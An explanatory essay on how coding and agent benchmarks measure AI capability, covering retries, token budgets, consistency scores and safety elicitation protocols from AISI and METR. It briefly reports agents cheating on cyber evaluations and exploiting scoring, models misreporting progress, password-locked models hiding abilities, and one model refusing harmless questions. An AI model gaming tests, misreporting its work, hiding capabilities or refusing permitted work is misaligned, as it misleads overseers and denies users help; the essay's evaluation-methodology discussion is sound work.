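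Several experiments support Premise 5. Pan and colleagues found that feedback changed the ranking of ten models on every dataset, and Yen and colleagues found that it could make the gap between models several times wider.

AISI, which estimates each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, found the same kind of effect on cybersecurity tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and newer models generally gained more than older ones. For models released over the past year, the measured trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

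However, many changes in ranking are small enough to be chance. The best models in Pan and colleagues' study tended to stay near the top, and Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness. The evidence that test conditions change the gaps between models' scores is stronger than the evidence that they change the ranking. These gaps still matter to a buyer, who might accept a cheaper model that is 5 points behind but not one that is 30 points behind.

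### What a success and a failure each prove

A correct program shows that the model can write one. A wrong program shows only that one attempt failed under one set of conditions. The difference is easy to quantify. If a model fails a task n times in a row, the highest success rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every independent attempt at a problem, the 95% upper confidence bound on its per-attempt success rate is 95% after one failure, 45% after five and 3% after 100. At that confidence level, a single failure therefore rules out only success rates above 95%.

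Even 100 failures on one prompt are weak evidence of how a model would do under other conditions. If an ambiguous prompt leads the model to the same wrong reading every time, adding one sentence to the prompt could make nearly all of its programs pass. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* lists as an open question how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input.

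A passing program doesn't prove ability if the tests are lenient, the model memorised the solution, or the agent cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to find runs in which an agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Under its guidelines, erratic scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, are also a warning sign because they may reflect a lucky guess or an ambiguous instruction.

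A single-pass score is a lower bound on the success rate for only some users. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 fully specified tasks in one attempt. A user who gives it the same specifications and can also retry and run tests should solve at least 60, because the first answer is always available and the tests help show whether to keep it.

The 60% single-pass score isn't a lower bound for someone who leaves out half the requirements or changes them every day, because it depended on a complete, fixed specification that these users don't provide.

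### When one attempt overstates ability

Benchmark prompts are usually much clearer than ordinary requests. Scores fall when the same requirement arrives in pieces, as in Laban and colleagues' study, or changes over several rounds, as in EvoCode-Bench. Some of the drop in EvoCode-Bench comes from its stopping rule.

A single attempt can also hide inconsistency. A developer who reviews every program can discard the occasional bad one, but an automated system that handles thousands of similar requests needs the model to be right nearly every time.

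In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency outside coding. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of one original and three close variants. They gave 18 models each question six times, with no demonstrations, system prompt or tools, so every answer was single-pass.

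Their strictest score requires a model to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers out of 16. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

The pass^4 metric requires all four tries to be correct, while pass@4 requires only one. The family score is the product of the pass^4 values for the family's four questions. Suppose a model tries each question six times and misses only once, on the fourth question. It has answered 23 of 24 tries correctly, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries at the fourth question exclude the miss, so pass^4 for that question is 5/15 and the family score is 33%.

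The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | All 16 tries in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the family score. Small gaps between models also grew. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and 29.4 on the family score, although refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 of those points.

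Only two neighbouring pairs among the 18 models swapped places, so in this test a ranking from one try would have been nearly right.

The models' errors were spread unevenly across questions. GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 tries right about 70% of the time if every try had a 97.8% chance of success, but its score was 92.4%. It failed a few questions almost every time and answered nearly all the others reliably. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

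More reasoning improved consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort, while its chance of at least one correct answer per family stayed at 100%. A test that gives full credit for one correct answer per family would not have shown this improvement.

The scores probably understate consistency on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which matter little for most coding tasks. The test also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Four people tried each original question once, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions left after the researchers dropped those that fewer than three people solved.

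### Elicitation in safety testing

Some evaluators test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. Overestimating this ability can lead to unnecessary precautions or a delayed release, while underestimating it can lead a company to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. An attacker can try many times in private and may need to succeed only once. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, avoiding underestimates of risky capabilities is a key priority for the institute.

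Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much a model could improve after its main training. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute needed to reach the improved score without the added technique. Most techniques in the study were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. A few solved examples in the prompt were worth more than 26 times the compute on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and less on other benchmarks. An agent called LATS was worth more than 10 times the compute on HumanEval, compared with few-shot prompting, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

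These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their policy advice remains more relevant. Since users can improve a model cheaply after its release, they suggested a safety buffer, with precautions starting at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

In METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous AI, evaluators improve the prompts, tools and training on practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They have done enough of this improvement work if another team could not rapidly and predictably raise the test score. The compute budget should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task, and someone should read every run that fell short of the maximum score to find out why.

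The protocol is meant for companies whose safety frameworks commit them to precautions when a model crosses a threshold. If a commitment requires 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, METR advises the company to repeat the tests until the results support that confidence, or else to treat the model as above the threshold. A company that relied on one unaided attempt per task could fail to notice that its model had crossed the threshold.

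The accompanying METR guidelines also address errors in the other direction. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators tuned the setup too closely to the practice set. Evaluators can check their elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't bring out the hidden ability, it may miss others too.

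Current practice follows much of this. METR first tests a new model on a small practice set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each test task and checks whether the model had enough tokens. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives pass@k as AISI's main statistic before a model's release. It also warns that pass rates don't show how a model succeeded, so two models with equal scores may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

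Token limits have become a larger source of underestimates. AISI explains that until recently, extra budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests because models got stuck early. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Safety decisions also need an upper limit on what a model can do, which is getting harder to estimate. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, but the data were compatible with anything up to 60 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Better elicitation can't solve this, because a model that succeeds on nearly every available task leaves too few failures to estimate its limit.

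### Choosing a regime for the purpose

How to evaluate a model depends on whether the goal is to find which model will do better in a particular use or to estimate the most a skilled and persistent user could get from one.

| Choice | Comparing models | Estimating the most a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same for every model, fixed before the results | Tuned for each model on separate practice tasks |
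| Requirement | As complete or vague as in the intended use | Complete and unambiguous |
| Attempts | The same number for every model | Many, with credit for any genuine success |
| Feedback | What users of the product would have | Anything a determined user could obtain |
| Harness | The same one, or the one each product uses | The best one available for each model |
| Failures caused by the setup | Fixed for all models, then a full rerun | Fixed and rerun, or counted as successes |
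| Result to report | Average score, uncertainty and cost | Highest score, budget, and whether it was still rising |

Using the same regime for safety tests and model comparisons can cause errors. Suppose a model's true score is 50% in each of three harnesses, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The highest of the three scores will average about 52.5%. In a safety test, this overestimate is acceptable because it errs on the side of caution. In a comparison, it gives the model an unfair advantage over a model tested in only one harness.

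The reverse mistake is to use a fixed comparison as an estimate of a model's limit. Testing every model with the same prompt and a low token cap may be fair and still hide most of what the strongest one can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing successive generations of models at the same wide range of budgets, which allows a fair comparison at each budget and shows whether scores are still rising at the highest one.

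The best score to compare also depends on the intended use. For an agent that works with a developer, the evaluator can measure the final result after a set number of corrections. For a system that runs without review, the share of tasks the model solves on every attempt is more informative than pass@k. For an autocomplete tool, which inserts one suggestion and cannot revise it, a single-pass score measures almost exactly what the user will get if the test prompts resemble the code the user is writing.
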